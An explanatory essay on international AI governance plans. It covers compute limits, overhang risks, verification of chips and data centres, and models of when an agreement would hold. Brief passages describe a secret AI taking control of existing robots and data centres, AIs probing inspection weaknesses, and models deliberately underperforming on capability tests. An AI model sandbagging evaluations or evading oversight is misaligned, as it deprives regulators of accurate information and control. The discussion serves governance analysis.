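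The two governments reach their agreement in 2029. Astral Codex Ten describes how they would then control the hardware. Inspectors at the few companies that design or make AI chips would ensure that new chips go only to licensed customers. Sales records and the size of large data centres would reveal where existing chips are, and the AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5% of them. Those chips would then move to data centres that the other country could inspect. Companies could train models only in these data centres and would have to publish their research, but not their models.

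Under the agreement, both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. From about 2030 they hold back software progress, so most of the improvement comes from additional compute. In 2035, when AI matches top human experts, they stop frontier gains for five years. Large numbers of these systems work on making more capable AI safe, and development resumes in 2040.

Most people would not experience this as a slowdown. The economy would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to an interview with the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo.

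### Why the plan lets compute grow

The AI Futures Project's main reason is safety, because developers with plenty of compute can use large models that reason in readable words and have less need for methods that nobody understands. The publication rule should also discourage research into new algorithms, because a company would have to share its findings with competitors. The group considers this an advantage, but a company might still profit from being first to use a new method. In a comment on the plan's announcement, a podcast host reports that one of the plan's authors has accepted that regulators would have to do most of the work of slowing algorithmic progress.

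More compute also makes the agreement more useful while it lasts. Astral Codex Ten cites two precedents for such an agreement collapsing. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but the two countries stopped cooperating in 2023 because of the war in Ukraine, and the last treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If an AI agreement is also likely to collapse eventually, a decade in which billions of expert-level AI systems work on safety is worth more than a decade in which little happens.

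The third reason is that growth in legal compute shrinks secret projects' share of the total. In one branch of the scenario, a hidden project has about 500,000 H100 equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's roughly 200 million. As that share fell, legal AI systems would stay far ahead of the hidden ones and could help defend against them.

These arguments depend on governments being able to get rid of the extra compute if the agreement fails. The AI Futures Project says it prefers growth in compute to progress in algorithms specifically for a reversible agreement, in which each side can destroy the other's chips.

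### The dry tinder objection

In his critique for Forethought, Tom Davidson compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds large structures out of dry wood to study the fire. The wood represents the compute that accumulates under the agreement. If the fire gets in, it spreads much faster than it would have before.

Davidson takes the growth rates from the plan's supplement. Compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year for three years from 2030, a total of 2.1, or roughly 100-fold by the start of 2033. It then grows by another 0.7 in 2033 and by about 0.2 a year for the next six years, a total of 1.9, or roughly another 100-fold by 2040.

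Davidson then applies the AI Futures Project's fivefold speed-up for every tenfold increase in compute. A hundred times the compute would make an intelligence explosion 25 (5²) times as fast, and ten thousand times the compute would make it 625 (5⁴) times as fast, which he rounds to 600. An explosion that would have lasted a year without the agreement would take about two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

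The assumed fivefold speed-up is a judgment, and small changes to it make a large difference after four factors of ten. The next table repeats the calculation with the other values given earlier, including both ends of the AI Futures Project's 80% confidence interval.

| Speed-up from ten times the compute | Speed-up in 2033 | Length of a one-year explosion | Speed-up in 2040 | Length of a one-year explosion |
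|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times (Gan) | 10 | 5 weeks | 100 | 4 days |
| 3.5 times (bottom of the range) | 12 | 4 weeks | 150 | 2 days |
| 5 times (used by Davidson) | 25 | 2 weeks | 625 | 14 hours |
| 6 times (best guess) | 36 | 10 days | 1,300 | 7 hours |
| 8 times (top of the range) | 64 | 6 days | 4,100 | 2 hours |

Compute growth is also uncertain. The plan's supplement gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year after 2033. Even with the fivefold assumption, the speed-up in 2040 would then be between about 240 and 1,600 times.

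The shortest times in the table are hard to believe, because extra chips cannot speed up some steps in research. If those steps made up 1% of the work in a one-year explosion, a 625-fold speed-up of everything else would shorten it to about four days, not 14 hours. If they made up 10%, the explosion would take more than five weeks, which would still leave governments very little time to negotiate a new agreement. Davidson's calculation is therefore better evidence that progress would be dangerously fast after a pause collapsed than that superintelligence would arrive within a day.

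How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the agreement. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster can hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion and the risk of extinction was only 10%, an agreement that collapsed could leave the world much worse off than no agreement.

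Davidson's second point is that more countries and companies would become able to start an explosion. If starting one took 10% of the world's compute in 2030, the same number of chips would be only a 100,000th of the total after 10,000-fold growth. Better methods would also reduce the number of chips needed. The agreement would then have to restrain many companies and governments, rather than the few it restrained at the beginning. Each might fear that another was about to cheat, and cheat first to avoid being overpowered.

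### Mutually assured compute destruction

The AI Futures Project knew about this problem before it published the plan. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes part of its answer as mutually assured compute destruction, in which the United States and China could each disable or destroy the other's data centres. The United States would put almost all of its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China's armed forces, and China would put its own in Canada. American chips would also need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running, and Chinese chips would need the same from the United States. If either country caught the other cheating, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the other's data centres.

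If this worked, a party that cheated would lose the extra chips before it could use them, so the overhang would matter much less. Davidson has three doubts about whether it would work.

His first doubt is about detection. If an explosion takes two weeks, inspectors who need several days to notice it may be too late. A country could also copy its new models and methods to another location before losing its data centres, and would then start the race to rebuild with a large advantage. Millions of expert-level AI systems could also help a government look for weaknesses in the inspections. Davidson suggests building safeguards into AI systems everywhere to stop them from doing this, but researchers also have to study those weaknesses to strengthen the inspections.

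The second is about acting in time. A country that planned to cheat could prepare to defend its data centres, so Davidson would ban it from keeping military forces near them. The arrangement also becomes more complicated as more countries reach the frontier. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres might be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States would then have to rely on China to destroy part of Europe's compute.

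Davidson worries most about whether a government would actually destroy a cheating rival's data centres. In nuclear deterrence, each country holds back because it expects retaliation. Here, the same fear would discourage a country from punishing a cheat, because it would expect to lose its own data centres in return. A cheat that kept its chip factories could soon replace its chips, and one that kept its robots could soon rebuild the factories, so the punishment would have to destroy most of both sides' physical economies.

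China would have a further reason to hesitate. In the plan, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%. Each country also stores some chips beyond its rival's reach, in proportion to what it owned before the agreement, when the United States had 80% of the world's compute and China had 8%. If all other chips were destroyed, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. This makes China's threat less believable than the American one, although the American government would also have to sacrifice most of its own economy.

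The arrangement deters both sides only if both sides' threats are believable. Davidson suggests that as the overhang grows, people should hand the decision to highly reliable AI systems, which would bomb data centres whenever they detected a violation. This would make the threats believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy before anyone had checked it.

Leaders might also fail to recognise a real violation. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* argues that the plan's greatest weakness is people's conduct, and *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, by the same author, adds that officials can receive evidence of cheating and explain it away. This makes Davidson's third doubt more serious, because a government that fears the consequences of responding has a strong motive to find the evidence unconvincing.

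The AI Futures Project calls Davidson's criticism constructive in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, and is open to other approaches. In the discussion of the announcement, it says a much longer pause might be better than *Plan A*. It also accepts that dismantling the chip supply chain could be as good or better, despite the advantage this would give a hidden project. Davidson leans towards the software path described earlier.

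Supporters of the plan argue that a government has little reason to defect and try to win the race if it believes uncontrolled AI would kill its own people. One participant in the same discussion objects that each country could still gain power from AI somewhat more capable than the agreement allows. Another replies that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would benefit from cheating. Neither argument shows what would happen after two or three changes of leadership, and Davidson doubts that governments would remain convinced of the danger for that long.

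### Checking declared chips and finding hidden ones

An agreement needs inspectors to confirm that declared data centres are doing only what their owners report, and to find out whether anyone has undeclared chips.

Nuclear treaties offer some encouragement. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) found no known major failures in the strongest widely used systems for verifying limits on nuclear weapons, their spread and their testing. There were at most a few serious attempts to cheat, and inspectors detected all of them. Weaker, earlier systems did miss major violations. The worst was a system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons that focused on the facilities countries had declared. Its failures suggest that even excellent monitoring of declared data centres would not be enough.

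The nuclear comparison is less reassuring about time. A nuclear programme usually takes years to produce a weapon, so inspectors can take several months and still be in time. Late in *Plan A*, an intelligence explosion could take less time than that.

The technology for checking AI data centres is at an early stage. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, describes workable approaches and argues that investment now would make future agreements cheaper and less of a security risk. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* is a working draft whose author asks engineers and policy experts to point out mistakes. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware company Amodo describes its own pilot, which repeats parts of a data centre's calculations to check what the centre was doing. Amodo sells its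 services in this field, so it has an interest in presenting the work as promising. The field needs public tests designed to find failures. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such methods and publishes the results, including the failures.

AI could eventually help with enforcement too. In the scenario, agreements become more stable once lie detectors work well on people, because a leader who refuses the test needs an excuse. The blog Bayesian Investor objects that AI would be weak at enforcement in the years when the agreement most needed it.

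The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and assumes a government would use them for the most dangerous project it could manage. It calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, which is one reason the plan does not continue indefinitely. The estimate depends mainly on how much the government's project could gain from better methods, since it would have few ways to get more chips. It might even lose some, if one participant in the discussion of the plan is right that most graphics processors fail after about five years of use.

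The same participant doubts that governments could slow progress in algorithms by more than half. Methods usually become 3.5 times as efficient each year. At half that pace, they would become about 500 times as efficient over ten years. If a hidden project with 500,000 H100 equivalents could use all of that progress, it could match 250 million H100s using 2030 methods, more than the world had at the start of 2029.

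A hidden project probably could not use all of this algorithmic progress. Another participant estimates that about 90% of it depends on large amounts of compute. If only a tenth of the progress, measured in orders of magnitude, worked on a small scale, the gain over ten years would be less than twofold. The danger from hidden projects therefore depends much more on whether new methods work on a small scale than on whether inspectors find 98% or 99% of the chips. A commenter replying under a copy of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* says that sudden breakthroughs that need far less compute than frontier models have been rare. But AIs that can do research at an expert level might find more of them than people have.

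A large legal economy could also help a hidden project in its final stage. In a world with few chips and robots, a secret AI smarter than all the others would still need years of visible construction before it had much power. In *Plan A*'s world, it might only need to take control of existing robots and data centres. This weakens the argument that more legal compute protects against hidden projects by leaving them further behind.

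### How long two rivals would keep an agreement

Gan asks when a country would rather keep an agreement than cheat, and how this changes as compute grows. The model has the same leader and follower as before. Both stop capability research for 36 months but continue safety research, and the follower stays six months behind. Compute still doubles every six months.

If the follower secretly resumes research on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it resumes after 24 months, it needs only 5.7 months, because it has 16 times the compute and four times the research capacity. Gan writes that "agreements have a clock" because the leader still appears to be just as far ahead but has less than half the time to discover the cheating and respond.

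The response in this model is to resume development, which is much cheaper than destroying data centres. Each country compares four outcomes:

| Outcome for one country | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| It cheats and its rival never responds | 3.2 |
| Both keep the agreement | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival cheats | 0.6 |

These values come from other assumptions. Gan gives survival a value of 1 and control over the future a value of 4, which the countries split equally unless one of them cheats successfully. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The value of keeping the agreement is then

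0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and calls the other inputs illustrative.

A country that considers cheating is taking a gamble. If it succeeds, it gets 3.2 instead of 2.5. If its rival finds out in time and resumes development, both end up racing and it gets only 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the probability of timely detection, p, satisfies

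p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

This gives p ≥ 0.32. A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating because the cheat has much more to lose than to gain.

As the pause goes on, inspectors have less and less time to achieve that 32% chance, so they have to look harder, which costs more. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race (2.5 − 1.0). At the price Gan assumes, monitoring costs more than this once a secret advance would take less than 6.9 months.

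| Months into the pause | Months a secret advance needs | Detections needed per month of cheating | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. They would keep the agreement only until month 18.9.

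Several changes to the agreement or the assumptions would move that date:

| Change | Agreement holds until |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never begins |
| Resuming development takes two months | month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | month 10.9 |

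Matched safety research helps because it makes keeping the agreement safer without making cheating or racing any safer. Gan estimates that it would cut the risk during a 36-month joint pause by about a third, from an assumed 10% to 6.8%, which raises the value of the agreement from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes slightly less tempting, and both countries are willing to pay for more monitoring. With monitoring at half price, the model reaches its limit at month 31.8. After that, the pause would end on schedule before a cheat could catch up.

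The model shows only when an agreement is possible. Racing from the start also remains a stable outcome, since neither country wants to pause if it expects the other to race. A 32% chance of detection may deter a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but one that cheats anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would require about four and a half times as much monitoring as the countries are willing to pay for, even at the beginning.

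The threat to resume development also has to be believable. It is in the main example, where racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. Gan also tries the much higher risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather let its rival cheat than join a race, so it has no believable threat until six months of safety research have made racing less dangerous. The agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Davidson's third doubt applies even when the response is far less drastic than bombing, because it is harder for a government to threaten a race the more it fears one.

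Gan also assumes that the leader loses its position as soon as the follower passes the leader's frozen level. In the model, a follower that did this would still finish the takeoff period after the leader, because the follower's research is much slower. If only finishing first matters, the follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating, and the deadline would disappear.

### Plan A's five-year pause

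*Plan A*'s halt from 2035 to 2040 lasts 60 months, more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example. But at 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, compute would take five years to grow tenfold, compared with about 20 months in Gan's model. Compute would therefore grow as much during the halt as in about 20 months of Gan's pause, slightly longer than the 18.9-month limit. At the lowest growth rate in the plan's range, the equivalent is 10 months, and at the highest it is 30.

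This conversion is rough, and somewhat pessimistic because a secret project would also gain less new compute while it ran. On these figures, verified safety research and slow growth in compute could plausibly keep an agreement in place for all five years. At the top of the range, they might not be enough without cheaper monitoring.

A larger difficulty is that *Plan A* would make the two countries more evenly matched. China's compute would rise from a tenth of America's to more than half, and published research would remove most of the American lead in methods. Gan finds that countries have less time to respond to cheating when they are nearly equal. A follower that is six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it has as much compute as the leader, and under Gan's main assumption about the cost of monitoring, the agreement never begins. If the countries are also equal in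 capability, any secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead, so the agreement can hold only if a small lead is not decisive. If gaining a decisive lead would take 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement holds until month 12.4, well short of the 20 months that correspond to *Plan A*'s halt.

Under *Plan A*, countries would also pause at a more dangerous point, when AI matches top human experts rather than when it can automate software engineering, as in Gan's model. Research at the *Plan A* level is ten times as productive in that model, so a secret project could probably get much further before anyone noticed. Compute also grows 100-fold in the plan's earlier years, between 2030 and 2033, as much as in 40 months of Gan's pause. The comparison is looser because legal AI keeps improving during those years, but inspectors would still have to become much faster while the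 inspection system was new.

Cheaper inspections would do most to offset this. If they cost half of Gan's figure, even a follower with as much compute as the leader could enter an agreement, and several years of practice before 2035 might bring the cost down. Inspectors would also have to detect cheating faster as compute grows. In Gan's example, inspectors take ten months to discover cheating. That is fast enough on the first day of the pause, but a year later a cheat would catch up in 8.6 months.

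## How can limits be lifted without a surge?

A reserve of chips cannot speed up AI while developers cannot use it for research, so an overhang matters only if a limit ends suddenly or developers evade the limit. AI Impacts therefore advises anyone designing a cap to think in advance about when it will end and what will follow.

### Planned endings, reversals and collapses

In a planned ending, the law ends the limit on a fixed date or once developers meet a condition. If the whole limit ends on a fixed date, every developer can start using its entire reserve that day. Ending the limit on a condition can be just as abrupt, because developers will prepare for the day they meet it. A government can avoid the surge by raising the limit in steps.

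In a political reversal, a legislature repeals the limit, a court strikes it down, or a government abandons it out of fear of a rival. A schedule for gradual release is also a law, so whoever ends the limit can usually end the schedule too. The schedule may still make repeal less likely, because companies that gain a little more freedom every few months have less reason to lobby for it. A legislature could also pass a separate fallback law so that a court ruling against the limit would not allow all the chips to be used at once. Neither measure would stop a government that had decided to race its rival.

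No release rule can protect against a collapse caused by cheating, because a country or company that secretly breaks a limit will also ignore the schedule for lifting it. The only protections are early detection, a believable response and a smaller reserve.

### Resuming on the original path

Gan describes how a developer could resume after a delay without catching up at all. If the delay lasts τ months and compute grows at the monthly rate G, the developer multiplies its usual research share by e^(−Gτ). Its research compute u months after resuming is then

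x₀ · e^(−Gτ) · K(τ + u) = x₀ · K(u)

where x₀ is the usual research share and K is the developer's total compute. A smaller share of a larger stock gives the developer exactly the research compute it would have had at the same stage without the delay. In Gan's model it therefore repeats the original path, and every new capability arrives τ months late. Gan calls this a replay.

Suppose the delay is 12 months and compute doubles every six months. The developer ends the pause with four times as much compute, so the research share is multiplied by e^(−12G) = 1/4 and falls from 50% to 12.5%. The 18-month takeoff period then ends at month 30, and the full 12-month delay remains. If the developer had returned immediately to 50%, only 5.2 months of the delay would have remained.

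The rule limits research to half of the compute the developer had τ months earlier, so a regulator could apply it without forecasting the growth of compute. After a year's pause, research could use half of the previous year's stock, which auditors could check against purchase and power records. But the rule covers only hardware, so if researchers found better methods during the pause, the replay would go faster than the original.

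The rule also leaves the overhang in place. In the 12-month case, 37.5% of the developer's compute is free for customers or safety research, and the developer could move it back to capability research overnight. Research compute would rise fourfold, or 0.6 orders of magnitude. Research would become twice as fast on Gan's assumption, and almost three times as fast on the AI Futures Project's best guess. While compute keeps doubling every six months, this gap neither shrinks nor grows. Gan's equations give the following results if the research share returns to 50% at different times after a 12-month pause:

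| Return to a 50% research share | End of takeoff period | Delay that survives |
|---|---|---|
| At once, at month 12 | month 23.2 | 5.2 months |
| Gradually, from month 12 to month 24 | month 25.4 | 7.4 months |
| At once, at month 18 | month 25.0 | 7.0 months |
| At once, at month 24 | month 27.3 | 9.3 months |
| Only after the takeoff period | month 30 | 12 months |

Repealing the limits at month 24 preserves most of the delay, but the developer then finishes the most dangerous part of the takeoff period in 3.3 months instead of six.

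With the gradual return, research compute doubles every three months instead of every six, but never jumps. Some of the delay is lost under any schedule, because a developer can use up its reserve only by moving faster than it otherwise would have. But a government can spread the catch-up over a longer time or postpone it until the danger has passed.

### A yearly limit on growth

AI Impacts suggests a ceiling on training compute that rises gradually instead of one that ends. It doesn't propose a rate, and the rate determines whether the reserve ever disappears. Suppose a 24-month cap has left an overhang of 1.0 orders of magnitude, and the world's stock of compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year:

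| Permitted yearly growth of training compute | Time until the overhang is gone |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | never, because it keeps growing |
| 3.3-fold | never, because it stays the same |
| 5-fold | nearly 6 years |
| 10-fold | just over 2 years |

Before any cap, training compute grew roughly fivefold a year. Limiting growth to that rate as the cap is raised would return progress to something like its old pace and use up the reserve of unused compute slowly, but the limit would have to stay in force through several changes of government. A tenfold limit could end sooner, but it would bring two years of unusually fast progress.

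Regulators would measure the number of calculations in each large training run. This is easier with a rising ceiling than a fixed one. AI Impacts points out that a fixed threshold becomes harder to police as compute grows, because more developers can afford a run of any given size. Developers could get around either kind of ceiling by splitting a large run into several smaller ones or by putting more compute into experiments.

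The regulator's main possible error is misjudging how fast methods improve. The estimate by Whitfill and colleagues has a 95% interval of 2-fold to 37-fold a year. If the limit let training compute grow fivefold a year, effective compute could therefore grow anywhere from 10-fold to 185-fold a year. A rule based only on the number of calculations would not adjust for how fast methods improve.

### Limits that follow the evidence

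A government could instead ease its limits according to what AI systems can do. The AI Futures Project would adjust its floors for customers and safety research using a score that combines several tests, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, perhaps with more weight on the ability to automate AI research. It would keep some of the tests private so that companies could not train their models to pass them.

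The same method could work for lifting the floors. If the floors left 7.7% of compute for capability research, the government could double that share to 15.4%, wait for the next results, and double it again only if progress had stayed within bounds. Each doubling would make research 1.4 times as fast under Gan's assumption, or 1.7 times as fast under the AI Futures Project's best guess. Lifting the floors in one step would make research at least 2.5 times as fast.

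Companies would want their models to score low and could cheat, most obviously by making them underperform on purpose. Even accurate results arrive late, since a change in research compute may take months to affect a finished model. If the regulator eased the floors too far, it could tighten them again after the next test because it would still control the chips, but it could not undo what the company had learned in the meantime. A capability score also doesn't measure whether a strong model is safe.

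*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) makes a theoretical case for limits that are adjusted as evidence comes in. In the model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. People learn about it by scaling it up, which they cannot undo, and by waiting, which delays any benefits. A company chooses how fast to scale up. It accepts more risk than society would, because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. It may also know things the regulator does not.

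Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a regulator gets the best guaranteed result by setting a cap for each period at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and revising the cap as it learns more. This holds whatever the company knows and however strongly it leans towards risk. If the company reaches the cap, it does what the regulator would have done. It may stop short, probably because it has seen bad news or expects to learn something by waiting. Society also gains when a company that likes risk chooses to be careful.

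They also prove that the adaptive cap is the only rule with this guarantee that is time-consistent, meaning that the regulator never later finds a rule that serves its goals better. This removes one reason for a regulator to drop a rule suddenly, which is that the rule no longer makes sense. A new government with different goals could still repeal the cap.

Despite its name, the "speed limit" could still allow a surge. The best cap could jump after very good news, because harm in the model depends on how advanced the technology is, not on how quickly it got there. A regulator who thinks speed itself is dangerous would also have to limit the size of each increase in the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them, and how to enforce them.

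### Permits for new compute

*Plan A* includes a cap and trade system for new compute, which would control hardware rather than research. A government could auction the permits and offer more each year as it became more confident. Astral Codex Ten describes how the plan puts auditors in chip factories, so the regulator could count chips as they left, weighted by performance.

Companies could cheat by understating a chip's performance, buying through front companies, or using processors that need no permit. They could also buy permits early and hold them, which would create a small reserve. Permits that expire if unused within a few months would prevent that.

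The regulator could use auction prices to judge how tight the cap was. A price near zero would mean the cap was not holding anyone back, while a sharp rise would be a sign of growing pressure to repeal it. If the regulator sold too few permits, it could offer more at the next auction, but selling too many would be harder to correct because the chips would last for years and their owners would resist giving them up.

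This design avoids a surge in supply, because compute can grow only as fast as the government sells permits and factories deliver chips. It doesn't cover chips that developers already have. If a use limit has built up a reserve, the government would need separate permits, each allowing its holder to move a certain amount of existing compute into capability research. It could sell a few more of these each quarter until the reserve was gone.

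A price alone would be a weak safeguard because the most optimistic company would pay it and keep going. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same two economists, finds that a fixed tax on research up to a hard quota gives the best guarantee when the regulator doesn't know what a company will learn. An auction with a minimum price and a strict limit on the number of permits would approximate that combination.

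### A limit on monthly risk

In the long run, the AI Futures Project would prefer a rule that limits danger directly. Several outside organisations would get the same access to a company's systems as its employees have, and would estimate the existential risk from its operations over a coming period. The government would average these estimates, giving each organisation's estimate the same weight for every company, and might require each company to keep its estimated risk below 1% a month.

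That is an enormous risk by the standards of other industries. As the group notes, American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total probability of catastrophe would be

1 − e^(−0.01 × 3 × 18) ≈ 42%

This is close to the 40% that the group thinks such a system could achieve.

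A risk limit is the only one of these designs that would restrain a surge without a separate release schedule. In Gan's model, the fastest permitted progress is

dF/dt = (c · e^S − h) / k

where c is the monthly limit, S is the stock of safety knowledge, and h and k are the state and step hazards before safety research reduces them. Compute does not appear in the formula. A company with ten times the chips may go no faster, unless it uses them to make its systems safer.

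Suppose the limit on risk is 5% a month and the current model accounts for 2%, which leaves 3% for new steps. If safety research then halves every risk, the current model accounts for 1%, which leaves 4% for steps that are each half as risky. The company may then go 2.7 times as fast. But if rushing made each step riskier, so that the monthly risk from steps rose with the square of speed, the company could go only 1.6 times as fast. The limit would therefore also account for the added risk of rushing, provided the assessors recognised it.

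The rule also lets companies comply in ways other than slowing down. They could use safer but less efficient designs, withdraw a model that had misbehaved, or write emergency plans in case a training run produces a stronger model than they expected.

Its weakness is that no existing method measures the risk. METR's existing assessment of AI companies gives no probabilities. Assessors would also have to agree on what counts as losing control. If the threshold is AI having killed a billion people, governments may lose the power to respond long before it is reached. An earlier marker, such as a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's data centres, is more useful but harder to agree on.

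Companies would press assessors to call their systems safe, and a government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. Violations of a compute floor are easier to prove than bias in an assessor's judgment. A monthly limit also gives companies little reason to fund safety research that will help only years later, and it may not account for the danger that rivals will steal or copy a model.

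Mistakes in the estimates could lead to more risk or more delay than intended. If the true risk were three times what the assessors believed, the 42% in the example would become 80%. If safety research worked less well than expected, companies would have to wait longer to stay under the limit. In Gan's scenario, a limit meant to delay them by 12 months delays them by 25 months if safety research is half as productive as in the main case, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

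In these cases, Gan assumes that full-speed development still carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The limit then raises that risk by 7 and 20 percentage points, because people live with dangerous models for so long. If the models are instead as dangerous as in the main case, weaker safety research also makes full-speed development riskier. If safety research is half as productive, the limit then reduces the risk slightly, from 93.5% to 88.1%, but still takes almost three years.

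### Promising low risk and a short delay together

A government with a foreign rival would want to limit both the monthly risk and the delay. Gan tests whether it could promise both. The risk limit is 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies, and no capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

With no safety research, the state hazard of the last model in the takeoff period would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the limit. (This is a rate, so it can be greater than 1.) Safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. With all compute devoted to it, each halving takes 2.9 months at the productivity in Gan's main case, or 17.2 months in total. The takeoff period may last at most 30 months, which is 18 at full speed plus the permitted delay. The lowest productivity at which the promise is possible is therefore

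17.2 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.57

of the main value. Below that, no rule can keep both promises, whatever the order or timing of the research.

Safety research may need to be more than 0.57 times as productive as in the main case, since the calculation behind that figure leaves no compute for building AI. Gan therefore constructs a policy that keeps both promises. For 12 months, all compute goes to safety research. The developer then replays the original path with 12.5% of its compute and gives the other 87.5% to safety. This policy works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as in the main case. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan cannot say whether any policy would succeed.

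At 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe, compared with 75% for full-speed development in the main case. This comparison understates the policy's benefit, because the risk at full speed would be above 75% if safety research were that weak. Customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, but they would get no service at all until month 30. Any company would struggle to survive that delay without public money, and a government would find it hard to defend.

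In this plan, growth in compute helps because it lets the developer repeat its original research with an eighth of its chips and use the rest to make the results safer. Without that growth, repeating the research would take the usual 50%. The same chips would allow a surge if the rule broke down, so for two and a half years a government must be able to control how companies use them.

The result also depends on early safety research remaining useful for later models. If half of the knowledge became obsolete over the takeoff period, the policy would need a productivity of 1.07, which is above the main value. With a takeoff period of 36 months, the required productivity would be only 0.59, but customers would lose 43% of five-year services.

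Nobody yet knows whether the true productivity is above or below any of these thresholds. It measures how much a month of research reduces the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, so there are no past cases to count. Much of that reduction would apply to models that don't exist yet. Researchers can test narrower things, such as how often a monitoring system catches a planted fault, but they have no reliable way to convert the results into a probability of losing control. Gan's main value rests on a judgment. Amodei thinks current models have greatly raised the productivity of safety research over the past few years, which is encouraging but isn't a numerical estimate.

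Better evidence would make the promise much less burdensome. If a regulator could rule out any productivity below Gan's main value, the developer could spend 7.5 months on safety research instead of 12. It could then resume with 21% of its compute for capability research, 40% for safety and 39% for customers. Customers would lose 4.1% of their services over five years.
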